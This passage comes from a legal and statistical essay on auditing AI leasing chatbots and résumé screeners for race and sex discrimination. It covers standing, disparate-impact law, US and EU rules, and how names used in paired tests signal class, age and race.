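- **Workday's own bias tests.** Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but this did not waive the privilege.
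- **Customers' applicant data.** Workday's contract let it hand over a customer's data under a court order, but it had no right to demand the data whenever it wished. It therefore did not "control" the data under Rule 34.

Meanwhile, some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get the data from Workday. The judge urged the parties to find a solution. She did order Workday to produce records about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports her reminder that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value." It attributes the ruling on customer data almost entirely to contract language, which other vendors can copy.

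Regulators have an advantage over private plaintiffs because HUD and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can subpoena records while they investigate a complaint, before anyone files a lawsuit. With a vendor's logs and its customers' records, an agency could follow an application from the first score to the final decision, but it may choose not to. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That order does not bind state agencies.

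A vendor can also cooperate voluntarily by giving an auditor a test account, keeping the model version fixed and turning individual instructions on or off. This would identify the cause of a disparity better than any covert test, but the vendor chooses what the auditor sees. Zollo and colleagues warn of "d-hacking," in which a company, deliberately or not, settles on a test that makes its system look fair. An auditor should therefore choose the prompts, check the test account against the live product and secure the right to publish before starting. The Harbor Group settlement achieved some of this under court supervision, since PERQ agreed to work with Open Communities on the chatbot's answers about vouchers.

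### Who is injured when the applicant is invented

A group that has tested the system in use still needs a plaintiff with standing to sue. In federal court, that means someone with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In the leading case on testers, *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Virginia landlord falsely told a Black tester that it had no apartments available, but told a White tester that it did. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. The White tester had no such injury because the landlord had given him truthful information.

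The fair housing group that ran the tests could also sue in its own right, because the landlord's lies had made it harder to run its housing counseling service. For decades, many courts read this part of *Havens* broadly and accepted the cost of an investigation as an injury.

The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a challenge by medical associations to the rules for an abortion drug. It held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose what a defendant does. The Court distinguished *Havens* because false information in that case had interfered directly with the group's counseling. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied the new rule to a Detroit fair housing center in *Fair Housing Center of Metropolitan Detroit v. Singh Senior Living, LLC* (on FindLaw). The trial judge had found standing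 because the center had devoted resources to testing and to counteracting what the tests revealed. The appeals court held that this was not enough and sent the case back for evidence of interference with the center's core activities.

The Fifth Circuit had already gone at least as far in *LA Fair Housing Action v. Azalea Garden* (2023), a case about automated screening. Over several years, testers from a Louisiana group asked an apartment complex whether a criminal record would matter. Staff consistently answered that the computer system would reject the application and that they had little discretion. The group sued alone, with no tester or renter as co-plaintiff. The court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the policy was unlawful. It reasoned that testing was the group's routine activity, so the cost of testing could not be an injury.

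A chatbot investigation should therefore include someone besides the organization. In the Harbor Group case, that person was Richardson, who actually wanted an apartment. A tester who personally received false information may also have standing under *Havens*, which remains good law for individuals.

The law is less clear when the applicant doesn't exist. Suppose a White investigator writes to the chatbot as Isabella Lopez, and it falsely replies that nothing is available. The investigator is a real person who received a false answer, and the Act forbids giving that answer to "any person because of race" or national origin. The text doesn't say the race must be the listener's own. But the tester in *Havens* received false information because of her own race, while this investigator can write again as Peterson, so a court could find that she suffered no real harm. Her case is weaker if the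 chatbot only sends Lopez the screening criteria, since nothing in that reply is false.

Automation makes the problem worse. If a program sends 5,000 pairs overnight and stores the replies in a file, no one is misled when they arrive. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose credit files contained a false terrorism alert had no standing to seek damages if the company had never sent the alert to anyone. A false reply that no customer read looks much like that unsent alert. When a researcher tests a bare model, there is usually no landlord or apartment, so nobody can have received a false statement about an apartment.

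In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court did not decide whether people who test websites from home have standing to sue, because it dismissed the case as moot. The plaintiff, a disabled woman, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked information about accessibility, though she did not plan to stay in them.

Employment testers have less legal authority to support their right to sue. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit held that two Black testers who had applied for jobs they did not want could sue under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, but not under Section 1981, an older law on race and contracts. The ruling binds federal courts in only three states. The testers had also applied in person, whereas an invented résumé has no real applicant whose opportunities an employer could limit.

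These rules limit who may sue but don't restrict the evidence a court may hear. Richardson could have relied on transcripts from any number of invented renters to prove that the chatbot's answer to her was a general policy. A government agency can bring an enforcement case without showing that a tester was hurt, and state courts can set their own standing rules. It therefore makes sense for most prompt auditors to find a real applicant and use the invented ones as supporting evidence.

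### Connecting a model's results to a product

Defenders of model-level audits reply that the deployed-system view asks for too much too early. An outsider can test a model in an afternoon for a small fee, and other researchers can repeat the work. Many products share a few underlying models, so a disparity in one of them suggests where to look next. A group that could test a live product only after discovery would never gather the facts it needed to reach discovery. This reply is persuasive for inquiries and, with other facts, for complaints. It doesn't make the model's behavior the landlord's behavior, and an audit offered to prove liability needs evidence of four connections:

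1. The product used the same model, in the same version, at the relevant time.
2. The audit used the product's own instructions, settings and data, or found the same disparity under a wide range of plausible ones.
3. The cue to race or sex reached the model.
4. The model's output changed what happened to people.

The fourth factor, how the employer uses the score, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model scores Lopez two points lower than Peterson on a 100-point scale. One employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. If only 3% of applicants score between 60 and 62, a two-point penalty can keep at most about 3% of applicants from getting an interview. Another employer interviews the top ten of 1,000 applicants. If the best 40 are all within two points of one another, the same penalty can move someone from first place to fortieth. In both cases, a recruiter who reads every résumé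 might correct the difference or might trust the model's scores.

Vendors and landlords hold most of the information about these connections, but an outsider can test their combined effect. The group could use a large model-level audit to find the kinds of inquiry that produce the widest gap, such as questions about income requirements. It would then write down its prediction and send a smaller set of matched messages to the live chatbot, including some kinds of inquiry that showed no gap in the model. If Lopez does worse only where the group predicted, the model is a likely cause. If the live chatbot treats both customers alike, the group has no case about those replies, even if the model showed a large gap. If Lopez does worse everywhere, the group has found a disparity in the product but should look for its cause in the landlord's instructions or software.

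## The view that real selection outcomes should carry the proof

An auditor can test the exact product an employer uses and still find nothing, because the harm may not depend on the name. Suppose a résumé screener rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year and recommends half of the other applicants for an interview. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have such a gap, the screener recommends 450 men and 350 women. Swapping James for Emily on any of these résumés doesn't change the recommendation, because the career history stays the same.

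Postcodes, colleges and credit records can have the same effect. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, renters in Massachusetts challenged a tenant-screening score that counted their credit history but not the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. A federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claim proceed in July 2023, and the parties settled the next year, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*. Supporters of this view conclude that proof should rest on selection rates, the share of real applicants in each group who got the interview, loan or apartment.

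### How a disparate-impact case works

The legal theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer's good intent does not excuse a test or diploma requirement that shuts out Black workers and has nothing to do with the job. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how the burden of proof then moves between the two sides. A woman rejected by the résumé screener would proceed as follows:

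1. **Identify the practice.** She points to the rule on career gaps. If she can't separate the screener's parts, Title VII lets her challenge the whole process as one practice.
2. **Show the disparity.** She compares the 35% selection rate for women with the 45% rate for men.
3. **Answer the justification.** The employer must show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because recent experience predicts performance.
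4. **Offer an alternative.** She can still win if the employer refused a less discriminatory rule that would have worked as well, such as counting total years of experience.

The chapter warns that AI may make the last two steps harder for her. An employer can say that it built the system to optimize what the business needs. Once every competitor uses AI, she may struggle to argue that the employer could manage without it.

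The usual measure for the second step is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Here it is 35/45, or 0.78. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies and does not decide a case. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not if it rests on too few applicants.

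The ratio is least informative when almost everyone succeeds. For example, the leasing chatbot fails to offer a viewing to Lopez 9% of the time and to Peterson 7% of the time. Their success rates are 91% and 93%, so the ratio is 0.98 and the chatbot passes easily, even though it turns Lopez away 1.29 times as often as Peterson. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all police officers of both races passed a drug test that used hair samples, but a federal appeals court still held that the Black officers had shown a disparity.

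Housing plaintiffs must also identify a policy that caused the statistical disparity they allege. The Supreme Court set this "robust causality" requirement in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), where it held five to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A Dallas nonprofit had argued that the state steered tax credits for low-income housing toward Black neighborhoods and away from White suburbs. The Court told judges to check for causality early in a case and to give defendants room to explain the valid interest that a policy serves. The nonprofit lost in 2016, when the trial judge found that it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy.

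### What selection rates leave out

Defenders of paired tests answer that outcome data are hard to get. In the Workday litigation, the magistrate judge refused to order production of customers' applicant data. Many landlords never record an applicant's race. An analyst can estimate race from names and addresses, but that brings back the uncertainty about names that outcome data were supposed to avoid.

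Public data may shrink too. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports that companies with at least 100 employees have filed since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). The reports show who works at a company but not who applied, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. They can reveal employers worth investigating, and the agency has used them to set priorities and guide some investigations. Starting July 1, 2027, Colorado will require employers to report such data to the state, in the federal format as it stood on March 1, 2026, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

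Selection rates also depend on who applies. Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 White applicants and 25 of 50 Black applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.0. It then advertises in Black neighborhoods and attracts 50 more Black applicants, most of them with less experience. It interviews 10 of them, which brings the total to 35 of 100 Black applicants and lowers the ratio to 0.70, even though more Black applicants are getting interviews and the employer's standards have not changed. The ratio can also rise if a company has a reputation for bias, because the people it would have rejected may stop applying.

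The defenders' best argument is that a gap between 45% and 35% could have several causes, such as the screener, the recruiters, the job advertisement or differences in experience. Regression can adjust for some of these, but the foreclosure cases show how long experts can argue over which variables to include. A paired test can isolate the cause if the auditor changes the suspect feature and keeps the name the same. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested an online lender this way for *Educational Redlining* (2020). It requested quotes for the same $30,000 loan for otherwise identical borrowers and found that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay nearly $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University.

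Such a test measures the penalty but not how many people it affects, so it works best alongside outcome data. In the résumé example, adding a career gap to an otherwise identical résumé cuts the chance of a recommendation from 50% to zero. Applicant records show that 30% of women and 10% of men have such a gap. The penalty therefore accounts for 0.50 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 10 percentage points, which is the entire difference in recommendation rates between men and women. An expert with both pieces of evidence could meet the robust causality requirement far more easily than one with selection rates alone.

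### What regulators ask of bias tests

Legislators have mostly favored the outcome view. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter surveyed 75 state and federal bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024 and found that the most common way to address AI bias was to regulate a system's outputs, for example through tests or audits for differences between groups. But the enacted rules vary widely, and some require no test.

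| Rule | Does it require a bias test? | What a paired-prompt audit would do |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, for automated hiring tools | Rarely satisfy it, and only as "test data" |
| California's employment rules (2025) | No | Count as evidence for either side |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No | Nothing for the law's own duties, but count as evidence in a discrimination suit |
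| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Count toward the duty without satisfying it alone |
| French Penal Code | No | Help to prove an offense, most securely if the applicant is real |

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the "selection rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit.

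The auditor normally works from records of real applicants. The city's rules allow test data when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary must then explain how the auditor produced the data. A paired-prompt audit might qualify as test data for a new tool with no history. But it would have to cover every category, and no first name or surname reliably signals "two or more races."

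California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. The rules don't require anti-bias testing, but they make it, or its absence, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defense. A court may consider the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, along with the results and what the employer did about them. A careful paired-prompt audit could therefore help the employer, or help the plaintiff if the employer ignored it. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which should make selection rates easier to calculate.

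California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. They generally let people opt out of such a decision or appeal it to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only ability to do the job and do so "without unlawfully discriminating." A business that relies on this exception will want evidence that its tool does not unlawfully discriminate, and a paired-prompt audit could be part of that evidence.

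A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed its replacement on May 14 (CBS News, 2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and does not require companies to test for bias. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain the software's role within 30 days of a bad outcome, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

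Some of these duties would still help an auditor. A rejected applicant can ask for the tool's name, developer and version number, which are often the hardest details for an outsider to find. Companies must keep compliance records for three years. The law also confirms that developers and the businesses using their tools can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it voids contracts that would shift one side's liability to the other. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these terms may lead companies to keep the safeguards that the legislature dropped.

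The law may not cover the leasing chatbot. It exempts "routine scheduling" and "customer service triage" that do not materially influence access to housing, and the landlord could argue that offering Peterson a choice of times is only scheduling. Lopez could answer that renters can't get the apartment without a viewing. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the new duties, is still writing the rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them.

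The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, but does not list private rental decisions. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and must test the system against metrics and thresholds they define in advance. The Act does not prescribe name swaps or impact ratios, so a provider could choose paired prompts as one of its tests. It would still have to document its data, risk management and arrangements for human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit tools.

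Unlike these rules, French law addresses whether a person may complain of discrimination that he or she went looking for. Since 2006, discrimination has been an offense under Article 225-3-1 of the Penal Code even if the victim asked for the job, home or service only to demonstrate the discrimination, as long as there is proof that it happened. American testers have to rely on *Havens* and the later standing cases for the same protection. But the French article refers to an offense against "one or more persons," so a prosecutor may have trouble with a fictitious applicant. The article also leaves the judge to decide how much a test proves.

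### The federal retreat

In the United States, support for the outcome view has weakened fastest at the federal agencies. President Trump's order of April 2025, Executive Order 14281, made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," as Financial Services Perspectives reports. The agencies have since acted on several fronts:

- **December 2025.** The Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal money.
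- **January 2026.** HUD proposed removing its Fair Housing Act rules on disparate impact, which would leave it with no codified test for such claims, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor notes.
- **August 2026.** HUD (2026) proposed removing the disparate-impact provisions in its own Title VI rules as well.
- **October 2026.** The EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

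The EEOC also plans to withdraw from the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. New York City's impact ratio would remain because it is part of the city's own rules.

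These changes matter most under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules, so when an agency drops them, nobody else can enforce them. Employment and housing claims are safer because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the employment statute and the Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act to include it. Private plaintiffs can still bring both kinds of claim, and many states have similar laws.

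HUD's main argument is that liability for outcomes pushes organizations to use race. It says a recipient of federal money must investigate disparities it may know nothing about, and then feels pressure to treat some groups differently to remove them. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this argument some support. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities, and a group of mostly White firefighters sued and won. But HUD overstates its case in its January Federal Register notice, which describes the old rules as presuming discrimination whenever outcomes vary. Those rules required the complainant to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity.

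Paired tests avoid much of this difficulty. If an employer finds that its screener scores the same résumé lower under the name Lopez than under Peterson, the employer can remove the names without targeting any group's share of interviews. Paired tests can also detect bias against any group, which may matter to the current EEOC, whose chair has urged White men to come forward with complaints.

The retreat therefore makes paired tests more important to anyone who needs a federal agency's help, since agencies still pursue disparate treatment. Paired tests still can't replace outcome data, because swapping names will never expose the rule on career gaps. A federal agency that finds that rule by other means now has less reason to act on it, so a woman with that complaint will do better with a private lawsuit or a state agency. Complainants who turn to disparate treatment must prove intent, which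 is difficult when the answer came from software.

### Whether a model's answer shows intent

When a leasing agent turns away a Black tester and welcomes a White one, a jury can infer what the agent was thinking. A well-controlled paired-prompt audit shows that the name changed the output, and it can be better evidence of cause than a test of a person. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer violates Title VII if changing the employee's sex would have led to a different choice. An auditor can make that change and rerun the same request. But the employers in *Bostock* knew what they were doing when they fired people, whereas a landlord may not know that its chatbot's answers change with the surname.

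If intent is necessary, someone must have had it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter lists the candidates: the many people whose past decisions are in the training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the system, and the customers who use it. Several companies may supply parts of one product, and the combination can change from one use to the next. The people whose decisions are in the training data never dealt with Lopez, and the developer may never have heard of the landlord.

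Intent is easiest to prove when a person chose the rule. If the landlord's instructions tell the chatbot to discourage people with Hispanic names, the instructions prove intent and the audit only confirms that the chatbot followed them. The government made a related argument in *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2022), alleging that Meta had intentionally discriminated by designing and using algorithms that disproportionately sent housing ads for mostly Black zip codes to Black users and ads for mostly White zip codes to White users. Meta quickly agreed to add a system that rebalances the results, so no court ruled on the theory.

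The case is harder if a fair housing group sends the landlord its results and the landlord changes nothing. The landlord might rely on the constitutional principle that knowing a neutral rule hurts one group is not the same as intending the harm. But a chatbot that treats Lopez worse because of her surname is not applying a neutral rule. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an employer's ban on fertile women in jobs that exposed them to lead was disparate treatment, even though the employer's stated motive was to protect the children they might conceive. By analogy, a landlord who knowingly keeps such a chatbot has adopted its policy. The landlord could reply that nobody wrote the policy down and that the group's test is wrong, so the quality of the audit still matters.

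A landlord who bought the chatbot in good faith and never saw a sign of trouble has the strongest defense. Some scholars would still hold that landlord liable, either as an employer is for an employee's acts or under a negligence standard. Ordinary employer liability is hard to apply because it usually depends on a person's wrongdoing, and a chatbot is not a person. Disparate impact is the more natural theory for a plaintiff suing such a landlord, as it is for those suing Workday, but federal agencies are abandoning it.

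A group that wants to prove disparate treatment should therefore send the company its written findings and the transcripts, then test again a few months later, using some prompts the company has not seen. A company that investigates and corrects the problem has done what the law is meant to encourage. If the gap remains, the group has evidence of what the company chose to do after learning about it.

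## Whether changing a name isolates race or sex

A company that receives such findings can reply that Caleb Peterson and Isabella Lopez differ in apparent sex as well as ethnicity, so the chatbot may have treated Lopez worse because she seemed to be a woman. The fair housing group can check this by also testing the names with the surnames swapped. If Caleb Lopez is treated as badly as Isabella Lopez, and Isabella Peterson as well as Caleb Peterson, the surname made the difference. But the surname Lopez may also suggest a lower income, a Catholic upbringing or a foreign birthplace, and swapping surnames can't separate these from ethnicity.

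### What else a name signals

Researchers have often chosen names by intuition or copied them from earlier studies. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, counted 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race, and fewer than one in five had tested how people read the names. He then showed first names, some with surnames, to 7,881 people in the United States and asked which race or ethnicity they associated with each. When the first names had a typically Black surname, more than 95% of respondents read DaShawn and Tanisha as Black, but fewer than 65% read Bria, Sade or Jasmine as Black.

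How often respondents gave the intended race varied with the social class associated with the name. Gaddis had New York birth records that listed mothers' race and education. Respondents gave the intended race 91.8% of the time for Black names given by the least educated mothers, but 59.5% of the time for those given by the most educated. About 92% of children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. An auditor who picks the names that people most reliably read as Black will therefore tend to pick names associated with less educated families.

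Distinctively Black names are also uncommon. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. An audit that uses such names provides weak evidence about how a model treats a Black applicant named Anthony or Ashley.

People also infer class from names when researchers ask them to. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys covering 1,000 full names. Americans associated White and Asian names with the most education and income, followed by Black names and then Hispanic names. One survey also stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, even when both had Ivy League degrees, though the gap was then much smaller.

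Names also signal traits other than race and sex. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as White than as Black. A comparison of Barbara with Jada may therefore measure age bias. In Germany, *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics* collected ratings of 2,000 first names for foreign origin and familiarity, and asked participants how religious they thought a person with each name would be. An Arabic name on a German or American résumé may suggest ethnicity, religion and foreign birth, and it is probably rarer than the name it replaces.

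Decision-makers might not act on the other things a name signals, such as class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence in their 2004 experiment that employers were inferring class from the names. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (2017), Butler and Homola reanalyzed an audit of legislators and found no sign that the legislators responded to the names' other signals, such as socioeconomic status. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys prompted people to think about class, whereas hiring managers get no such prompt. Auditors should therefore test for class as a possible confound, but it is not a proven flaw in every study that used names.

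Auditors can now choose names from published ratings. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, rate 1,000 first names for perceived race and 336 of them for 26 other characteristics. They found that these other characteristics vary widely even among names of the same race and sex, so an auditor can consider them when choosing among such names. *Validated Names Selection*, a website built on a 2023 dataset by Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, lists 600 names with ratings for race, citizenship, income and education.

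Names that people reliably identify by race can still be poor choices for an audit. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, took the 40 first names that Gaddis's respondents had identified most reliably. They gave every Black name the surname Washington and every White name the surname Becker, leaving out Denzel Washington because it is a famous actor's name. These names signal race strongly, but they probably also signal class. And because each group has only one surname, anything peculiar about Washington or Becker affects the whole group. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, avoided that problem by using at least 670 different full names per group, none of them on more than 12 résumés.

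### How equal groups can get unequal results

Even if an auditor found names that signaled only race, Heckman and Siegelman's 1993 critique of paired tests would still apply, because it doesn't depend on any average difference between the groups.

A hypothetical employer accepts any applicant whose known quality plus unknown quality passes a bar, which is the same for everyone. Known quality comes from the résumé, so it is the same for both members of a pair. Unknown quality is everything else that enters the employer's judgment. It follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of zero in both groups, but its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 in Group A and 1.5 in Group B.

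| Known quality | Group A passes | Group B passes | What a paired test would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 16% | 25% | Bias against A |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% | No bias |
| One unit above the bar | 84% | 75% | Bias against B |

A weak candidate passes only if their unknown quality is unusually high, and very high values are more common in the group with the wider spread. A strong candidate fails only if their unknown quality is unusually low, which is also more common in that group. Employers therefore appear to favor that group when the résumés are weak and to disfavor it when they are strong. Researchers usually send résumés of about the same quality, and they rarely know whether employers consider them weak or strong compared with those of real applicants.

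*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) solves this problem by using résumés of different quality. If quality not shown on the résumé varies more in one group, a better résumé will raise that group's pass rate by less. In the table, moving from one unit below the bar to one unit above adds 68 percentage points for Group A but only 50 for Group B. A researcher can use this difference to find the ratio of the two spreads, and then calculate any real penalty.

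The formula is: pass rate = Φ((*k* − *p*) / *s*). Here *k* is how far the résumé is above the bar, *p* is the penalty the employer applies to the group, *s* is the spread of unknown quality, and Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. Suppose the employer does discriminate and subtracts 0.3 from everyone in Group B. The group's pass rates are now 19% for the weak résumé and 68% for the strong one. A researcher who sent only weak résumés would compare 19% with Group A's 16% and conclude that the employer favored Group B. With both kinds of résumé, the researcher can recover the truth:

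1. Convert the pass rates back into distances on the normal curve. They are −1.00 and 1.00 for Group A, and −0.87 and 0.47 for Group B.
2. Compare how far the better résumé moved each group. It moved Group A by 2.00 and Group B by 1.34, so Group B's spread is about 1.5 times as wide.
3. Take the midpoint of Group B's two distances, −0.20, and multiply it by 1.5. The result is −0.30, which is the employer's penalty.

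The method assumes that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups, which may be false. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Employers may believe that the qualities a résumé doesn't show vary more among Black applicants, or they may give Black applicants less credit for the same skills, which would itself be discrimination. Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications, because a difference in the spread of unseen qualities should weaken the effect of each qualification by the same proportion.

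When Neumark applied the correction to this experiment, the estimated penalty for a Black name rose from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. These four estimates are imprecise, and only the largest is statistically significant at the 5% level. All four became significant when he dropped the résumé features that fit his assumption poorly, but he had used the same data to decide which features to drop.

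Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), applied a statistical correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six labor studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. In a Malaysian study, a 15-point disadvantage for Malay applicants became a 24-point advantage. But some estimates lost significance only because the correction made them less precise. In a Canadian study, the estimated penalty for Pakistani applicants barely changed, from 7.3 points to 7.6, but was no longer significant.

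### What changes when a model decides

A prompt auditor controls every word the tester contributes, so accent, nerves and clothing can't differ within a pair. The auditor can also measure differences in the spread of scores, which Heckman and Siegelman could only describe. Suppose a screening model gives the same résumé a different score on each run, with the same average for Peterson and Lopez but a wider spread for Lopez. A cutoff would then produce the pass rates in the table. An auditor who saves the scores as well as the decisions can compare the averages and spreads directly.

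A leasing chatbot either offers a viewing or doesn't, so the auditor has no score to compare. The auditor should therefore send inquiries at several levels of qualification, such as incomes below, near and well above the landlord's minimum, and report the result at each level. An overall average could hide opposite effects. Neumark regards an effect that comes only from unequal spread as an artifact of sending résumés from a narrow range, and knew of no legal writing that treated it as discrimination. If the auditor can obtain a realistic mix of applicants, the overall gap will reflect what happens in use. But if a well-qualified Lopez has a 75% chance of a viewing and an equally qualified Peterson has an 84% chance, Lopez is still worse off because of her name, even if a less qualified Lopez benefits.

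Models also infer traits that the prompt never states. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are common among Santiago's elite. Eight models had to divide 100 points among possible universities and schools for each surname. Seven gave significantly more points to high-status institutions when the surname was elite than when it was common. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 points. All eight also gave these institutions more points for elite surnames than for equally unfamiliar surnames with no elite association, so rarity doesn't explain the result.

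The models made little use of this association in decisions. When they scored matched candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in five of the eight models. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite names. This is good evidence that a model can make an association with a surname without using it in decisions. But the prompts contained clear evidence about each candidate, and a model may rely more on the name when the prompt contains little else. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, the gaps disappeared in most scenarios when the prompt supplied a relevant number, such as a car's estimated value. Adding descriptive detail without a number had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps.

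### Whether anyone can change race alone

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, argues that race cannot be isolated as the usual rationale for an audit assumes, by switching one attribute of a person and leaving the rest alone. She argues that race is a social category, and that the meanings and unequal positions a society attaches to it are part of what it is. In 2020, she and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar argument about sex and machine learning, claiming that some of the features engineers treat as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category.

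If they are right, an auditor who matches names on class removes part of what race means in the United States rather than isolating race. Crabtree and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among researchers. Some see the class signal as a "feature, not a bug," because associating Black people with poverty may be one way racial discrimination works. Others see it as a flaw and look for names that differ only in race.

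The legal reply is that a court asks whether the decision-maker responded to a perceived trait, so it doesn't need to imagine Lopez living the same life as a non-Hispanic White woman. The *Hilltop* judge wanted proof that the agent knew the caller was Black, and didn't ask for a theory of what being Black consists of. Similarly, an auditor can change a signal and observe the response without settling what race is. This reply is persuasive for disparate treatment, but it doesn't tell the auditor which associated traits to hold constant. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right that statistics alone can't answer that question.

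The law supplies part of it. Neumark and Rich cite a federal employment rule that employers must judge people on their "individual capacities" and not on characteristics generally attributed to their group. An employer who assumes that Lopez is poor because she is Hispanic has therefore discriminated, and an audit should count the effect of that assumption. But a model might instead penalize any name that is common among less educated families, whatever the person's race. An auditor can separate the two with names that vary in both respects. Suppose a model recommends interviews at these rates:

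| | Name suggests less education | Name suggests more education |
|---|---|---|
| White | Jordy, 50% | Jake, 60% |
| Black | DaQuan, 42% | Jabari, 52% |

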